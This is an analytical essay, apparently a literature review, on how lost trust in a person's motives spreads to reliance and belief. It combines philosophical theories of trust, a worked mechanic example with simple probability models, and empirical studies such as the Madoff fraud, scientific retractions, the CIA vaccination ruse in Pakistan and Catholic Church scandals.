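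"Regardless of motive" may be too broad. In another of Bennett's examples, a forgetful friend agrees to come to dinner on Thursday and then accepts a second invitation for the same evening. By luck, both invitations are to the same dinner, so she will turn up as agreed. Her host can count on seeing her, but he wouldn't take her coming as evidence that she is trustworthy.

The case of the shipwrecked sailor is harder for Hawley to explain, because the sailor felt betrayed even though his rescuers kept their commitment to save the officers first. Kirton argues that it would be ad hoc to say the rescuers also had an implicit commitment to the sailor, and that the explicit rule was there to release them from any such commitment. The sailor also understood the rule, so his sense of betrayal did not come from confusion about it.

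That leaves the possibility that the sailor felt betrayed although nobody had betrayed him. Kirton agrees that the rescuers weren't to blame, but thinks a theory of trust should explain why trusters are open to this feeling. Hawley's defenders might deny that a theory of trust has to explain it. They could say that the rescuers were trustworthy and that the sailor had trusted them to do more than they had undertaken to do. Even so, it is hard to explain why the rescuers' decision hurt him so much without mentioning how little his life seemed to matter to them.

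Kelsall tries to defend theories like Hawley's by considering the relationship in which trust occurs. John trusts Charlie as a friend, and keeping a secret as a friend means keeping it out of goodwill, so Charlie has failed him. Trustworthiness in other relationships requires other motives. Renfield serves Count Dracula out of fear and a desire for immortality, and Kelsall stipulates that nothing could defeat these motives, whereas Van Helsing might conceivably abandon his friends. Renfield is therefore more trustworthy as a minion than Van Helsing is as a friend. But Dracula has to keep Renfield frightened, and Kelsall thinks Van Helsing's kind of trustworthiness is higher in quality.

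This suggestion seems the most useful in the debate. If the driver trusted the mechanic only as a mechanic, his fear of inspectors may not matter much to her. If they had become friends over the years, and he had often told her that he would never cheat her, discovering it would be much worse. The suggestion would also explain why people's intuitions about motives change so much from one example to the next.

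### Several kinds of trust

Simpson thinks it is a mistake to look for a single attitude that all trust consists in. Goodwill theories don't account for the irritated doctor, or for oligarchs who feel no affection for one another but trust one another to fix prices. Theories about holding people responsible don't account for a two-year-old who looks forward to the breakfast her father will make, since she is too young to have the necessary concepts. People also use the word "trust" for different things in ordinary speech. A man who says he will trust his wife and not be jealous is talking about a feeling, while a patrol that follows a scout, trusting him to spot an ambush, is doing something.

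On this pluralist view, "trust" is an umbrella term for different but related kinds of trust. Simpson suggests that they grew out of the idea of relying on other people's free cooperation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers are still looking for what unifies trust. They could fairly say that past failures don't prove the next definition will fail. Simpson argues that the word "trust" has too many legitimate uses for one definition to cover, and that disputes over counterexamples tend to reveal that people use it differently. He may be right, but on this pluralist view, the claim that "lost trust spreads" isn't definitely true or false until someone says which kind of trust was lost.

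Simpson doesn't count relying on people who cooperate because of threats as trust, because they don't cooperate freely. It isn't obvious whether this applies to the fearful mechanic. A man with a gun to his head isn't cooperating freely, but most people who obey consumer law presumably are, even if they would rather not. A pluralist who thought the mechanic was cooperating freely could say that the driver has lost one kind of trust, her comfortable feeling about why he is honest, but kept another, her well-founded confidence in his diagnoses.

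### How far the doubt should reach

A lot depends on the assumption that fear is the mechanic's *only* reason for honesty. Many decent mechanics would also hate to pay a £5,000 fine. If his conscience would have kept him honest without the fear, he passes every test above, or comes close. The driver needs to know what he would do if the inspections stopped. She can't learn this from three years of accurate invoices, because a mechanic who cared about her would have written the same ones as a mechanic who feared the council.

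The kind of motive matters as well. Bennett describes two close friends, Andrea and Ben. Andrea spends a year abroad, and when she returns, Ben's tastes have changed and he no longer finds her jokes funny. He withdraws as kindly as he can, and the friendship ends. Andrea had trusted him to go on caring about her, so her trust is disappointed, although he has done nothing wrong. But she has no new reason to think he would lie to her or keep a drill he had borrowed. Losing trust in someone's affection may hardly affect belief and reliance, while losing trust in their conscience should affect both. The outward half of the one-way claim is therefore more plausible for some motives than for others.

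Whether trust and reliance can separate also depends partly on how trust is defined. On Hawley's theory, the driver can't trust the mechanic to do a job without relying on him to do it, so if she stops relying on him, she also stops trusting him. On Baier's theory, the two can separate, as they did for the wife with the spies.

Most of these philosophers weren't writing about how doubt spreads, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from each philosopher's account of what trust is.

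| Theory | Object of trust | The fearful mechanic | Predicted spread of doubt after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Concern for the truster, or for what she cares about | Trust ends | To matters where only goodwill protects her |
| Encapsulated interest | An interest in serving hers, usually to keep the relationship going | Trust ends, unless he also wants her custom | To all dealings with her, once he no longer needs the relationship |
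| Participant stance | A person she holds responsible | Undecided | Undecided |
| Normative expectation | Acting as he should | Trust can continue while he does | To his other duties, especially those without penalties |
| Responsiveness | Being moved by her dependence on him | Trust ends | To anything she depends on him for that nobody checks |
| Commitment | Keeping his commitments, from any motive | Trust can continue while he keeps them | To other commitments he seems unlikely to keep |
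| Pluralism | Varies with the kind of trust | One kind may end while another continues | Varies with the kind of trust |

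## How lost trust in motives spreads to reliance

A driver catches her mechanic inventing a fault. If she then stops buying tyres from him and asks for her spare key back, her doubt has spread from one repair to matters in which he has never cheated her. Part of the one-way claim is that people who lose trust in someone's motives tend to rely on that person less in other matters too, and often have good reason to.

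D'Cruz thinks how far distrust spreads depends on what it is about. Doubts about skill can be fairly narrow, although he notes that they also tend to spread. A homeowner who doubts a man's skill with wiring may still be happy for him to do the plumbing. Doubt about someone's quality of will, meaning how much he cares about others and whether he wishes them well, "seems by its nature more general". If the man doesn't care whether he harms her, she has reason to worry about the plumbing as well as the wiring.

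But most people who cheat still have some scruples. A mechanic who overcharges a driver by £80 has shown that he will take her money, but he might still be horrified at the thought of sending her out with faulty brakes. What she doubts him about should probably depend on his motive. If it was greed, she should be wary wherever he can profit at her expense, which includes much of a garage's work but not all of it.

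D'Cruz accepts a limit of this kind. He says it can be reasonable to rely on someone for certain tasks at work while deeply doubting his good will or moral character. For example, the driver might let a man she despises change her oil because he would gain nothing by doing it badly.

Some evidence suggests that people's impressions spread in the direction the one-way claim predicts. Graczyk (2025), in *I’d rather call you dumb than shady, or wouldn’t I?*, asked 372 people to imagine a stranger. Some imagined a player in the Trust Game who had received £6 and either kept it all or shared it equally with the person who had trusted him. Others imagined someone who had or hadn't answered at least five out of ten intelligence-test questions correctly. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the decision about the money as more informative about the stranger than the test result (5.32 against 3.68).

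Everyone then rated the stranger's morality and competence. Among people who knew only what the stranger had done with the money, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.60. Among people who knew only the test result, the correlation was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. So people seem to have inferred a stranger's intelligence from his fairness, but not the reverse.

This experiment measured only impressions, and nobody in it had to rely on anyone. Keeping the money in an anonymous game is also selfish rather than dishonest. People thought sharing the money was more revealing than keeping it (5.62 against 5.01), which doesn't fit the common idea that one bad act tells you more about a person than one good one.

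### Checking or leaving

Like the wife with the spies, the driver could keep relying on the mechanic if someone checked his work. Suppose a good repair is worth £100 to her after she has paid for it, and an unnoticed bad repair costs her £900. A second garage will inspect the work for £30, and it always catches a bad repair before it does any harm. Let p be the probability that the mechanic does the job properly.

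If she relies on him without checking, her expected gain is 100p − 900(1 − p) pounds. If she pays for the inspection, it is 100p − 30 pounds, because a bad repair then costs her only the fee. If she stays away, it is zero.

Inspection is worth paying for when the average loss it prevents, 900(1 − p), is more than £30. This is true when p is below about 0.967, meaning the chance of a bad repair is more than one in thirty. She should leave when p is below 0.30, because then even a checked repair isn't worth the fee.

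| Probability of a good repair | Value without checking | Value with checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | £90 | £69 | Rely without checking |
| 0.95 | £50 | £65 | Check |
| 0.80 | −£100 | £50 | Check |
| 0.50 | −£400 | £20 | Check |
| 0.20 | −£700 | −£10 | Leave |

Suppose the driver was 99% sure of a good repair before the invented fault and is only 80% sure after it. She should keep using the mechanic but pay for inspections. Each job is now worth £50 to her instead of £90, even if he never cheats her again. If no inspection were available, she should have left as soon as her confidence in a good repair fell below 90%.

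The driver's sums so far would be the same if p had fallen because the mechanic had become careless or his eyesight were failing. But a dishonest mechanic may be harder to check, because he can find out what the second garage looks at and cut corners elsewhere. A clumsy mechanic's mistakes don't depend on what the garage inspects. If the inspection catches only half of the dishonest mechanic's bad repairs, the driver should leave once p falls below about 0.87, so at 0.80 she should already have gone. If it catches fewer than a third, it is never worth paying for. So at the same p, it can make sense to check a clumsy mechanic but leave a dishonest one.

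Her decision also depends on her alternatives. The threshold of 0.30 assumes that staying away is worth nothing to her. If a garage across town offers repairs worth £65 to her on average, she should leave her mechanic once p falls below 0.95.

Staying with a mechanic she distrusts can be uncomfortable. D'Cruz points out that people are under pressure to hide their distrust, and that showing it to someone they have to rely on risks insulting him. If she has the car inspected across town, the mechanic at least needn't know.

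### Skill combined with bad motives

If a skilled cheat is harder to catch, competence should be less reassuring in someone whose motives are bad. Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea about governments in *The causes of perceived government trustworthiness*, with 11,930 people in Britain, Croatia, Spain, Argentina and France. In their conjoint experiment, each person saw pairs of imaginary governments whose features varied at random and said which one they would tend to trust more. If a feature made no difference, governments with that feature would be chosen about half the time.

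In the four countries other than Britain, governments that acted in their own interests won 38% of the time, and those that acted in citizens' interests won 57%. Competence mattered somewhat less, with incompetent governments winning 43% of the time and competent ones 57%. Openness had a similar effect. In Britain, where the list of features was a little different, motives and competence mattered about equally, and corruption mattered most. But a corrupt government presumably has bad motives too, so the British result is hard to compare with the others.

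Devine and colleagues also looked at how the features combined in the four countries. Their numbers seem to show that a competent self-serving government would still do better than an incompetent self-serving one, though its competence would help it less than usual. Competence on its own added about fourteen percentage points, while the interaction adjusted the separate effects of competence and motives by about three. The researchers call the interactions small, but they also conclude that being competent "is actually a negative" for a government that doesn't serve its citizens, which seems too strong.

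The weaker conclusion is also easier to believe. If the driver had to choose between two crooked mechanics, she would probably want the one who could fix brakes, but his skill would reassure her less than the same skill in an honest mechanic.

The experiment is a limited test of reliance. The governments were imaginary, and people were asked about trust, which they may have understood as confidence in motives, results, or both. People may also rely on a government they distrust, as when a citizen has to send her children to its schools.

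### Relying on people despite doubts

People sometimes rely on others whose motives they doubt even when they could easily refuse. In another experiment in Graczyk's dissertation, 316 students each played two games in which they could keep €5 or send it to a stranger. In the Trust Game, the €5 became €15 if sent, and the stranger could keep all of it or return half. In the "competence game", if the student sent the €5, both players received €7.50 if the stranger had answered at least five of ten general knowledge questions correctly, and nothing otherwise.

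Sending the money pays on average only if the chance of success is better than two in three. The students expected 48% of strangers to share the money and 63% to pass the quiz, so by their own estimates they should mostly have kept it. Yet 69% sent the money when the result depended on the stranger's fairness, and 60% when it depended on the stranger's knowledge. More of them took the risk in the game where they were more pessimistic. They underestimated the strangers in both games, since 69% shared the money and 79% passed the quiz.

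A later online study of 387 people found a bigger gap, with 62.5% relying on a stranger's fairness and only 35.9% on a stranger's intelligence, though they again expected less of strangers' fairness than of their intelligence. In a different study that Graczyk describes, people knew they had only a 32% chance of meeting a suitable partner, but just over half still sent the money when fairness was at stake.

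The proposed explanation is that refusing to rely on someone's fairness insults him. A person who goes to the toilet in a café may leave her bag at the table because taking it would suggest that her neighbour is a thief. It is less offensive to suggest that he might not know the answer to a quiz question, such as the official language of Guatemala. In the online study, people who thought the decision about the money revealed a lot about someone's character were more likely to send it. There was no such pattern for the intelligence test.

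This doesn't refute the outward half of the one-way claim, because the strangers hadn't done anything wrong. The driver owes her mechanic less courtesy once she has proof that he cheated. But while she only suspects him, she may keep relying on him after she has begun to doubt him. She might pay for brake pads she doesn't believe she needs because asking for a second opinion would be embarrassing.

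An older experiment suggests the opposite. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, recruited 145 people in the Boston area and offered some of them a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. Chance decided the outcome for one group, while a second participant decided it for another. The second participant could either take $15 and leave the first person $15, or take $22 and leave the first person $8. Those offered the gamble had to say how likely the $15 must be for them to give up the certain $10.

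Someone who cared only about average winnings would accept any probability above about 29%. People asked for an average of 37% when chance decided the outcome and 54% when another person did. A third group asked for only 32% in a gamble that also affected the winnings of a second person who had no say in it. So concern about the other person's winnings doesn't seem to explain the 54% figure.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that being betrayed is worse for people than losing the money alone, and call their reluctance to risk it betrayal aversion. The averages show roughly how much worse. If people otherwise cared only about average winnings, they behaved as though getting $8 from an unlucky draw was worth about $7.65, but getting $8 from someone who had taken advantage of them was worth only about $4.

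People might dislike giving up control or having to judge a stranger, rather than the risk of betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that their data can't rule this out. But they note that employers in other experiments paid to punish untrustworthy employees, which looks more like a reaction to betrayal. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later ran a similar experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and people again generally asked for better odds when another person decided the outcome.

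In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, however, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) found no sign of betrayal aversion in two laboratory studies with 841 participants. They made sure participants thought their chances were the same in a trust game and a lottery. Participants were more willing to risk their money in the trust game.

One possible explanation is that the experiments differed in whether caution could offend anyone. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's study, the second participants didn't know that the first had been naming minimum odds, so asking for high odds couldn't insult them. Keeping the money in an ordinary trust game is closer to an open refusal, even if both players are anonymous. People may dislike both risking betrayal and showing suspicion, and act on whichever dislike is stronger at the time. This is a guess, but it would fit a driver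 who says nothing to her mechanic and books her next service somewhere else.

Betrayal aversion would change her earlier result only slightly. If being cheated felt like losing another £300, the value of p below which she should pay for inspections would rise from 0.967 to 0.975.

### Doubt about people who did nothing wrong

A breach can also make people less willing to rely on others who had no part in it. In December 2008, the American financier Bernard Madoff's investment business turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) studied 3,951 other investment advisers, after excluding firms that had allegedly invested with Madoff. They compared advisers in places with many Madoff victims to those in places with few, before and after the fraud came to light.

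Advisers with victims near their offices lost about 6.7% of the assets they managed, relative to other advisers. Using a measure based on where clients lived, Gurun and colleagues estimate that clients withdrew about $363 billion because of the fraud. Less than 5% of that could be due to victims' own losses. There was no sign of the money returning within four years. Advisers whose clients lived in more affected areas were also over 40% more likely to close.

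Madoff's fraud emerged during a financial crisis, and his victims tended to be older and richer than average. People like them might have pulled out of risky investments anyway. Gurun and colleagues therefore compared advisers in areas of similar wealth, age and religious makeup, and the gap between more and less affected advisers remained. The two groups had also followed similar trends before the fraud emerged. These results make the crisis a less likely explanation, though it is hard to rule out completely.

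Much of the money went to banks, which people also had to rely on. Bank deposits rose by about 4% in areas with more victims, and banks seem to have received at least 27% of the withdrawals. Like the driver who starts paying for inspections, these investors changed what they relied on, giving up the chance of higher returns for deposits that seemed harder to steal.

Some of the investors' doubt was reasonable. Madoff was a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange and had registered his firm with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. A whistleblower had been sending the regulator evidence against him since 2000. So investors learned that a well-connected adviser could be a crook and that the regulator might fail to catch him.

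Investors don't seem to have reacted only to how easily an adviser could steal from them. Advisers who hold their clients' money or securities themselves can steal much more easily, yet they didn't see significantly larger withdrawals. Gurun and colleagues suggest that clients may not have understood the difference. The effect was also concentrated in states with both many victims and large Jewish populations. Madoff was Jewish and had found many of his victims through Jewish social circles and charities, so investors in those states were more likely to know a victim or identify with one.

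Advisers who also helped clients plan their finances were almost unaffected. That work involves getting to know people, and Gurun and colleagues think it builds trust. If they are right, a client's trust in her own adviser could withstand what she had learned about Madoff. The study doesn't show whether an honest mistake that lost as much money would have frightened investors as much.

Doubt can spread further, to people in general. In *What is a "sense of foreshortened future?"*, Ratcliffe, Ruddell and Smith (2014) use "one-place trust" to mean a confidence in other people that isn't directed at anyone in particular, which is close to Jones's basal security. They argue that harm people inflict deliberately, such as torture or sexual assault, can destroy it. Most of us sit down next to a stranger on a train without considering that he might attack us, but a survivor may no longer be able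 to.

Ratcliffe and colleagues doubt that this loss of trust is just a change of belief, since most people already know that torture happens. They compare it to a lecturer losing her confidence. The lecture theatre starts to look daunting, and telling herself that she is a good teacher may not help, even if she believes it. They also stress that the loss of trust can have causes other than deliberate harm.

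In *When trust is lost*, Bell, Robinson and colleagues (2018) compared 32 people who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after deliberate harm by others with 22 healthy people. Everyone played several rounds of the Trust Game with a cooperative partner and with an unfair one. Both groups adjusted their investments to how the partner behaved, and they invested similar amounts with the unfair partner. But the people with PTSD invested less than the healthy group with the cooperative partner, and those with higher trauma scores invested even less.

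In the study, people with PTSD from deliberate harm gave less than other participants to the partner who treated them well, but were no more guarded than others with the partner who treated them badly. This is what one would expect if a breach by one person made it harder to rely on others. But the study was small, and it didn't include people with PTSD from accidents or natural disasters, so it can't show that deliberate harm made the difference. The people with PTSD may also have been less trusting before they were harmed.

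## How lost trust in motives spreads to belief

A driver who distrusts her mechanic can keep using him if a second garage checks his work, but it is harder for her to believe what he tells her. Suppose she has caught him inventing a fault, and on her next visit he says her brakes need replacing. He may be telling the truth, and if he is, she would be foolish to ignore him. How much she should believe him depends largely on whether he would have said the same thing if the brakes had been fine.

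### Sincerity and competence

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything people tell one another. Accepting it requires trusting that the speaker is both sincere and competent. Faulkner (2021), in *The Presumption of Assurance*, describes how speakers can fail in either respect, by lying or by saying things they "do not have the authority to back up".

Dishonest people and incompetent people make different patterns of errors. A mechanic with poor eyesight will condemn some good brakes and pass some bad ones. A dishonest mechanic errs in whichever direction makes him money, and he may know what state the brakes are in. If a driver overheard him telling his apprentice that her brake pads would last another year, she would have good reason to believe it. Overhearing the mechanic with poor eyesight would tell her no more than asking him would.

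### Taking someone's word

A driver whose mechanic says her brakes need replacing can come to believe it in two ways. She can treat his statement as evidence, reasoning that brakes usually do need replacing when he says so, and that hers therefore probably do. Or she can take his word for it. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that she trusts him only if she takes his word. If she instead works out how likely he is to be right, she is treating him "like a good thermometer", an image Hieronymi borrows from the philosopher Richard Moran. A thermometer that gives her a wrong reading is faulty, but it hasn't betrayed her.

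Moran holds an assurance view of testimony. On this view, a speaker who tells people something also offers a guarantee that it is true, and those who accept the guarantee hold him responsible for what they come to believe. Moran compares treating a statement purely as evidence to hearing an apology and concluding that the other person probably feels remorse, without ever accepting the apology. The conclusion may be correct, but the speaker was asking for a different response.

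Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, likewise treats telling someone a fact and showing her the evidence as very different ways of entitling her to believe it. If the mechanic holds up a brake pad and the driver can see that it has worn down to the metal, his character hardly matters, as long as the pad came off her car. If he only tells her that it has worn down, she is relying on his word.

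Liars also offer guarantees, so Faulkner argues that a guarantee gives the hearer a reason to believe only if she trusts the speaker. If she trusts him, she presumes that he is telling the truth and is in a position to know it. After a breach, the driver can no longer presume this about the mechanic, so the same words no longer give her the reason to believe him that they once did.

After a breach of trust, a person's word is still more useful as evidence than as a guarantee. Someone who knows that her thermometer reads three degrees high can still use it, and a driver who knows which way her mechanic shades the truth can still learn from him. She can hardly correct his guarantee in the same way, because she is no longer willing to let him answer for what she believes. The contrast may be less sharp than this, since Faulkner thinks that the logic by which trust supports belief also applies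 to evidence. A person reading a thermometer presumably also takes it for granted that it works.

Hieronymi thinks that taking someone's word requires confidence in her goodwill as well as her judgement. A driver who doubts a mechanic's goodwill can't take his word, however skilled the mechanic is. Lost trust in motives therefore seems to spread almost automatically to belief, at least when believing means taking someone's word.

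But counting on someone's goodwill isn't quite enough for trust, since confidence tricksters do that too. Hieronymi offers a tentative account of what they are missing. A woman who intends to go to a lecture at noon expects to be there because the topic looks interesting or the speaker is a friend, not because she has predicted it from her past behaviour. Someone who trusts another person relies on that person's reasons in a similar way. The driver expected an honest diagnosis because she assumed it would matter to the mechanic that she was depending on him for one. After a breach, she has to go back to predicting what he will do.

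Someone who has lost trust in a person can't make herself believe that person by making an effort. Hieronymi discusses a drama class exercise in which a person closes her eyes and falls backwards, and the others catch her. Someone who isn't sure they will catch her can still decide to fall, perhaps because the group needs to build trust. But suppose a friend is accused of a serious mistake at work and denies it. She wants people to believe her, not just give her the benefit of the doubt. Anyone who doubts her can decide to act as if she is innocent, but Hieronymi thinks they can't decide to believe it.

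Holton accepts that people can't simply decide to believe something, but he thinks they can decide to trust a speaker and come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi replies that such a belief would be unstable. If a driver knew she believed her mechanic only because she wanted to be on good terms with him, she would realise that she had no grounds for the belief, and if she was rational she would lose it. Hieronymi seems right, though people are not always this rational about their friends.

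If so, politeness affects belief less than it affects reliance. To avoid insulting a mechanic she doubts, the driver can leave her car with him and nod at his diagnosis, but she can't believe the diagnosis out of politeness. She can, however, look for other reasons to think it is true. If the brakes have been grinding for a week, she may well believe him when he says they have worn out, even if she doubts his honesty.

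### What a doubtful diagnosis is worth

A simple model shows how much a breach should reduce belief when the driver treats the mechanic's statements as evidence. Suppose that, before he looks at her brakes, there is a 0.5 chance that they need replacing. An honest mechanic gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether or not the brakes need replacing. A dishonest one says "replace" to everybody. Let *s* be the probability that her mechanic is honest.

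If the brakes do need replacing, he will say so with probability *sa* + (1 − *s*). If they don't, he will still say "replace" with probability *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*). These add up to 2 − *s*. Since bad brakes and good brakes were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the brakes need replacing, once he has said so, is

(1 − *s* + *sa*) / (2 − *s*).

Before the breach, the driver thinks her mechanic is almost certainly honest (*s* = 0.98) and very good at his job (*a* = 0.95). When he says "replace", she should be 93% sure that he is right. If *s* falls to 0.5, she should be only 65% sure.

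If 2,000 drivers are split evenly between honest and dishonest mechanics, the honest mechanics say "replace" to 475 drivers who need new brakes and 25 who don't. The dishonest mechanics say it to 500 who need them and 500 who don't. So 975 of the 1,500 drivers who hear "replace" need new brakes, which gives the 65%.

If the mechanic instead says that no work is needed, the driver can be 95% sure of it whether *s* is 0.98, 0.5 or 0.1. In the model, only an honest mechanic ever says this, and he is right 95% of the time.

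| What the driver thinks of him | *s* | *a* | Chance that "replace" is right | Chance that "no work needed" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and skilled | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Possibly dishonest, but skilled if honest | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Honest but less skilled | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A mechanic who says that no work is needed loses a sale, so the statement is against his interest. Doubts about his motives give the driver no reason to disbelieve statements like this, but doubts about his competence do, because a less skilled mechanic is less reliable whatever he says. If *a* falls to 0.75, she should have less confidence in both answers. After a breach, she should become less confident only in the answer that serves his interest.

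She also shouldn't conclude that a liar's statements are false. Even if she were certain that the mechanic was dishonest, hearing him say "replace" would leave her at 0.5, where she started. She would have reason to believe the opposite only if he were more likely to say "replace" to people with good brakes than to people with bad ones. At *s* = 0.5, his word is still weak evidence. If a second garage, which she trusts as she once trusted him, also says "replace", she should be 96% sure, compared with 93% if she had asked only the second garage.

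A value of 0.5 for *s* is rather generous to a mechanic she has caught inventing a fault. If honest mechanics never invent faults, *s* should be zero. A value of 0.5 suits weaker evidence, such as a neighbour's complaint or a false diagnosis that might have been a careless misreading.

The advice to be selective depends most on the assumption that dishonest mechanics always say "replace". A cleverer one might sometimes tell a customer that her brakes are fine so that she will believe him about the gearbox. Suppose dishonest mechanics say "no work needed" to one customer in five, whatever the state of the brakes. At *s* = 0.5, the chance that this answer is right falls from 0.95 to 0.82. The drop would be the same if they gave that answer because they hadn't bothered to check. Dishonesty and carelessness may well go together, though the model treats a dishonest mechanic's skill as irrelevant.

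The driver also has to know where the mechanic's interests lie. A mechanic who has to do a repair free under warranty profits by finding nothing wrong, as does one who is selling her the car. In those cases, saying "replace" goes against his interests, and "no work needed" is the claim to doubt. If she doesn't know about the warranty terms, or about a cousin who is paying him to send customers elsewhere, she may believe the wrong statements.

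The starting probability of 0.5 also matters. If the grinding noise had already made her 90% sure that the brakes needed replacing, then at *s* = 0.5 she should be 94% sure after he says so. His dishonesty makes much less difference to what she should believe when she has good evidence of her own than when she has none.

If a driver believes her brakes need no work because the mechanic loses money by saying so, she is not taking his word for it. The assurance view makes it easy to distinguish believing what he says from believing him, and she does only the first. He might be hurt to learn this, but her belief about her brakes is well founded. On the evidence view, then, lost trust in motives removes some beliefs and leaves others unchanged. On the assurance view, the driver loses something even if none of her beliefs change, because she no longer takes the mechanic's word.

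### Doubt about a scientist's earlier work

The model covers a speaker's next statement, but a breach of trust can also cast doubt on his earlier ones. Scientists face this problem when a journal retracts, or formally withdraws, a paper, because they may already have used the author's other work. Few can repeat all the experiments they read about, so they depend on other scientists' honesty as well as their skill.

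Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, studied what happened to researchers' reputations after a retraction. They compared citations to the researchers' earlier, unretracted papers with citations to work by authors who had no retractions. Citations to the earlier papers fell by 10% on average. Azoulay and colleagues say one would expect this if readers had inferred that the work "was mediocre all along".

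They also looked at the cause of the retraction. Eminent scientists suffered a larger drop than less distinguished ones after fraud or misconduct, but there was no sign of a difference after an honest mistake. Readers may have trusted eminent scientists a great deal, then learned from the fraud that they didn't deserve it. But fraud by a famous person also tends to be bigger news, so more readers may have heard about it.

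The finding somewhat supports the idea that people treat breaches and errors differently, but it only compares the penalties for eminent and less eminent authors. It doesn't show that fraud brings a larger penalty than error for everyone. Some loss of citations after an honest mistake would also be reasonable, since a scientist who made one serious mistake may have made others.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of belief. A scientist might stop citing a paper she still believes because she doesn't want a known fraud in her bibliography, or keep citing one that nobody should believe. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) mentions a 2021 analysis by Hsiao and Schneider, who found that only 5.4% of passages citing a paper after its retraction acknowledged the retraction. For one fraudulent clinical trial, 96% of the later citations that researchers analysed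 did not acknowledge the retraction. Many of the citing authors may not have known about it. A breach can change what people believe only if they hear about it and connect it with things they learned years ago.

### The CIA's vaccination campaign

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. To find out, it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city. It planned to get DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. Afridi hired junior health workers who didn't know what the campaign was for. US forces killed bin Laden that May, and in July The Guardian revealed the ruse.

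As far as anyone knows, the vaccines were safe. What the health workers told parents about them may well have been true, just as a mechanic who tells every customer to replace her brake pads will sometimes be right. The deception was about the campaign's purpose.

The Pakistani Taliban had been spreading rumours about vaccines for years, including the claim that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. The ruse made these rumours more believable. The Taliban then accused health workers of spying for the CIA, and a religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi's case as proof that "polio agents could also be spies".

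*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared vaccination rates among children born before and after the news broke, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. The main sample covered 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. The study counted a vaccination only if an interviewer had seen it recorded on the child's vaccination card. Vaccination rates fell by between 23% and 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th percentile.

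Parents' doubts seem to have extended beyond vaccines. In areas with more Islamist support, parents of sick children became less likely to consult a doctor or other formal health worker, and families turned more often to traditional birth attendants. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also estimate that a district one standard deviation higher in Islamist support had about 0.8 more polio cases a year, an increase nearly as large as the average district's yearly count.

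A shortage of vaccines is an unlikely explanation. Official records show that the number and size of vaccination drives didn't change more in one kind of district than in the other. Attacks on health workers began only in July 2012, at the end of the period in which the children were born, and the region with the worst violence was not in the sample.

Accepting a vaccine is a form of reliance, so lower vaccination rates don't directly show what parents believed. Fear of the Taliban could have kept some parents away, although local conflict explained little of the results. The best evidence about belief comes from comparing boys and girls. For each standard deviation of Islamist support, rates for polio and for the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine fell by about three percentage points more among girls than among boys. Fear of spies doesn't easily explain this, since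 a spy looking for bin Laden's relatives would want DNA from boys as well. But according to the rumours, vaccines would sterilise girls in particular. Some parents seem to have both doubted the health workers and started to believe the people accusing them.

It is hard to say how much of this the ruse caused by itself. Mainstream newspapers and television covered it widely, but vaccination fell more where people didn't use or trust mainstream media, and where more people supported the Taliban and got their news from religious leaders. In districts with little Islamist support, vaccination rates at each age were much the same before and after the news. So learning of the breach probably wasn't enough to turn most parents against vaccines, and it seems to have done the most damage where someone was ready to tell them what to conclude from it.

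Parents had some reason to be wary of a stranger at the door with a vaccine kit, because they now knew that one vaccinator had worked for a man working for the CIA. They had much less reason to think the vaccine would harm their children, since the CIA had a motive to lie about who was behind the campaign but no obvious motive to sterilise anyone. By the reasoning that applies to the mechanic, the revelation should have affected belief in only some of what vaccinators said.

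Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think it was natural for parents who distrusted the health workers after the ruse to question the vaccines as well. They acknowledge that one might have expected the ruse to create distrust only of the workers, but they don't think anyone can cleanly separate the two kinds of distrust. Parents can't easily judge from experience whether a vaccine works, since a healthy child might have stayed healthy without it. Like a driver who has heard no grinding noise and has only the mechanic's word, they depend on what they are told. Doubt about the speaker's motives can then easily become doubt about everything the speaker says.

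The effect also faded somewhat. Children born after mid-2012 were less affected than those born in the months after the news broke.

### Leaving the Church

Scandals in the US Catholic Church seem to have had a different effect. In *Losing my religion*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) identified 3,024 scandals between 1980 and 2010 that involved news reports of alleged sexual abuse by a member of the clergy. Most of the reports appeared decades after the alleged abuse, which makes it less likely that something else happening in the parish at the time explains the results. Before the scandals broke, the affected areas had also followed much the same trends as others.

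Among people in a national survey who had been raised Catholic, the share who went to religious services more than once a month was 12.2 percentage points lower four or more years after a scandal than it would otherwise have been. The average share was 61%. Donations to Catholic charities in the affected areas also fell by about 13%, though that estimate is imprecise.

Belief in God and in an afterlife hardly changed. Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimate that a scandal raised belief in God by 0.6 percentage points and belief in an afterlife by 1.2 points in the long run, but neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The share of people who prayed every day fell by about six points, but that drop could also have been due to chance.

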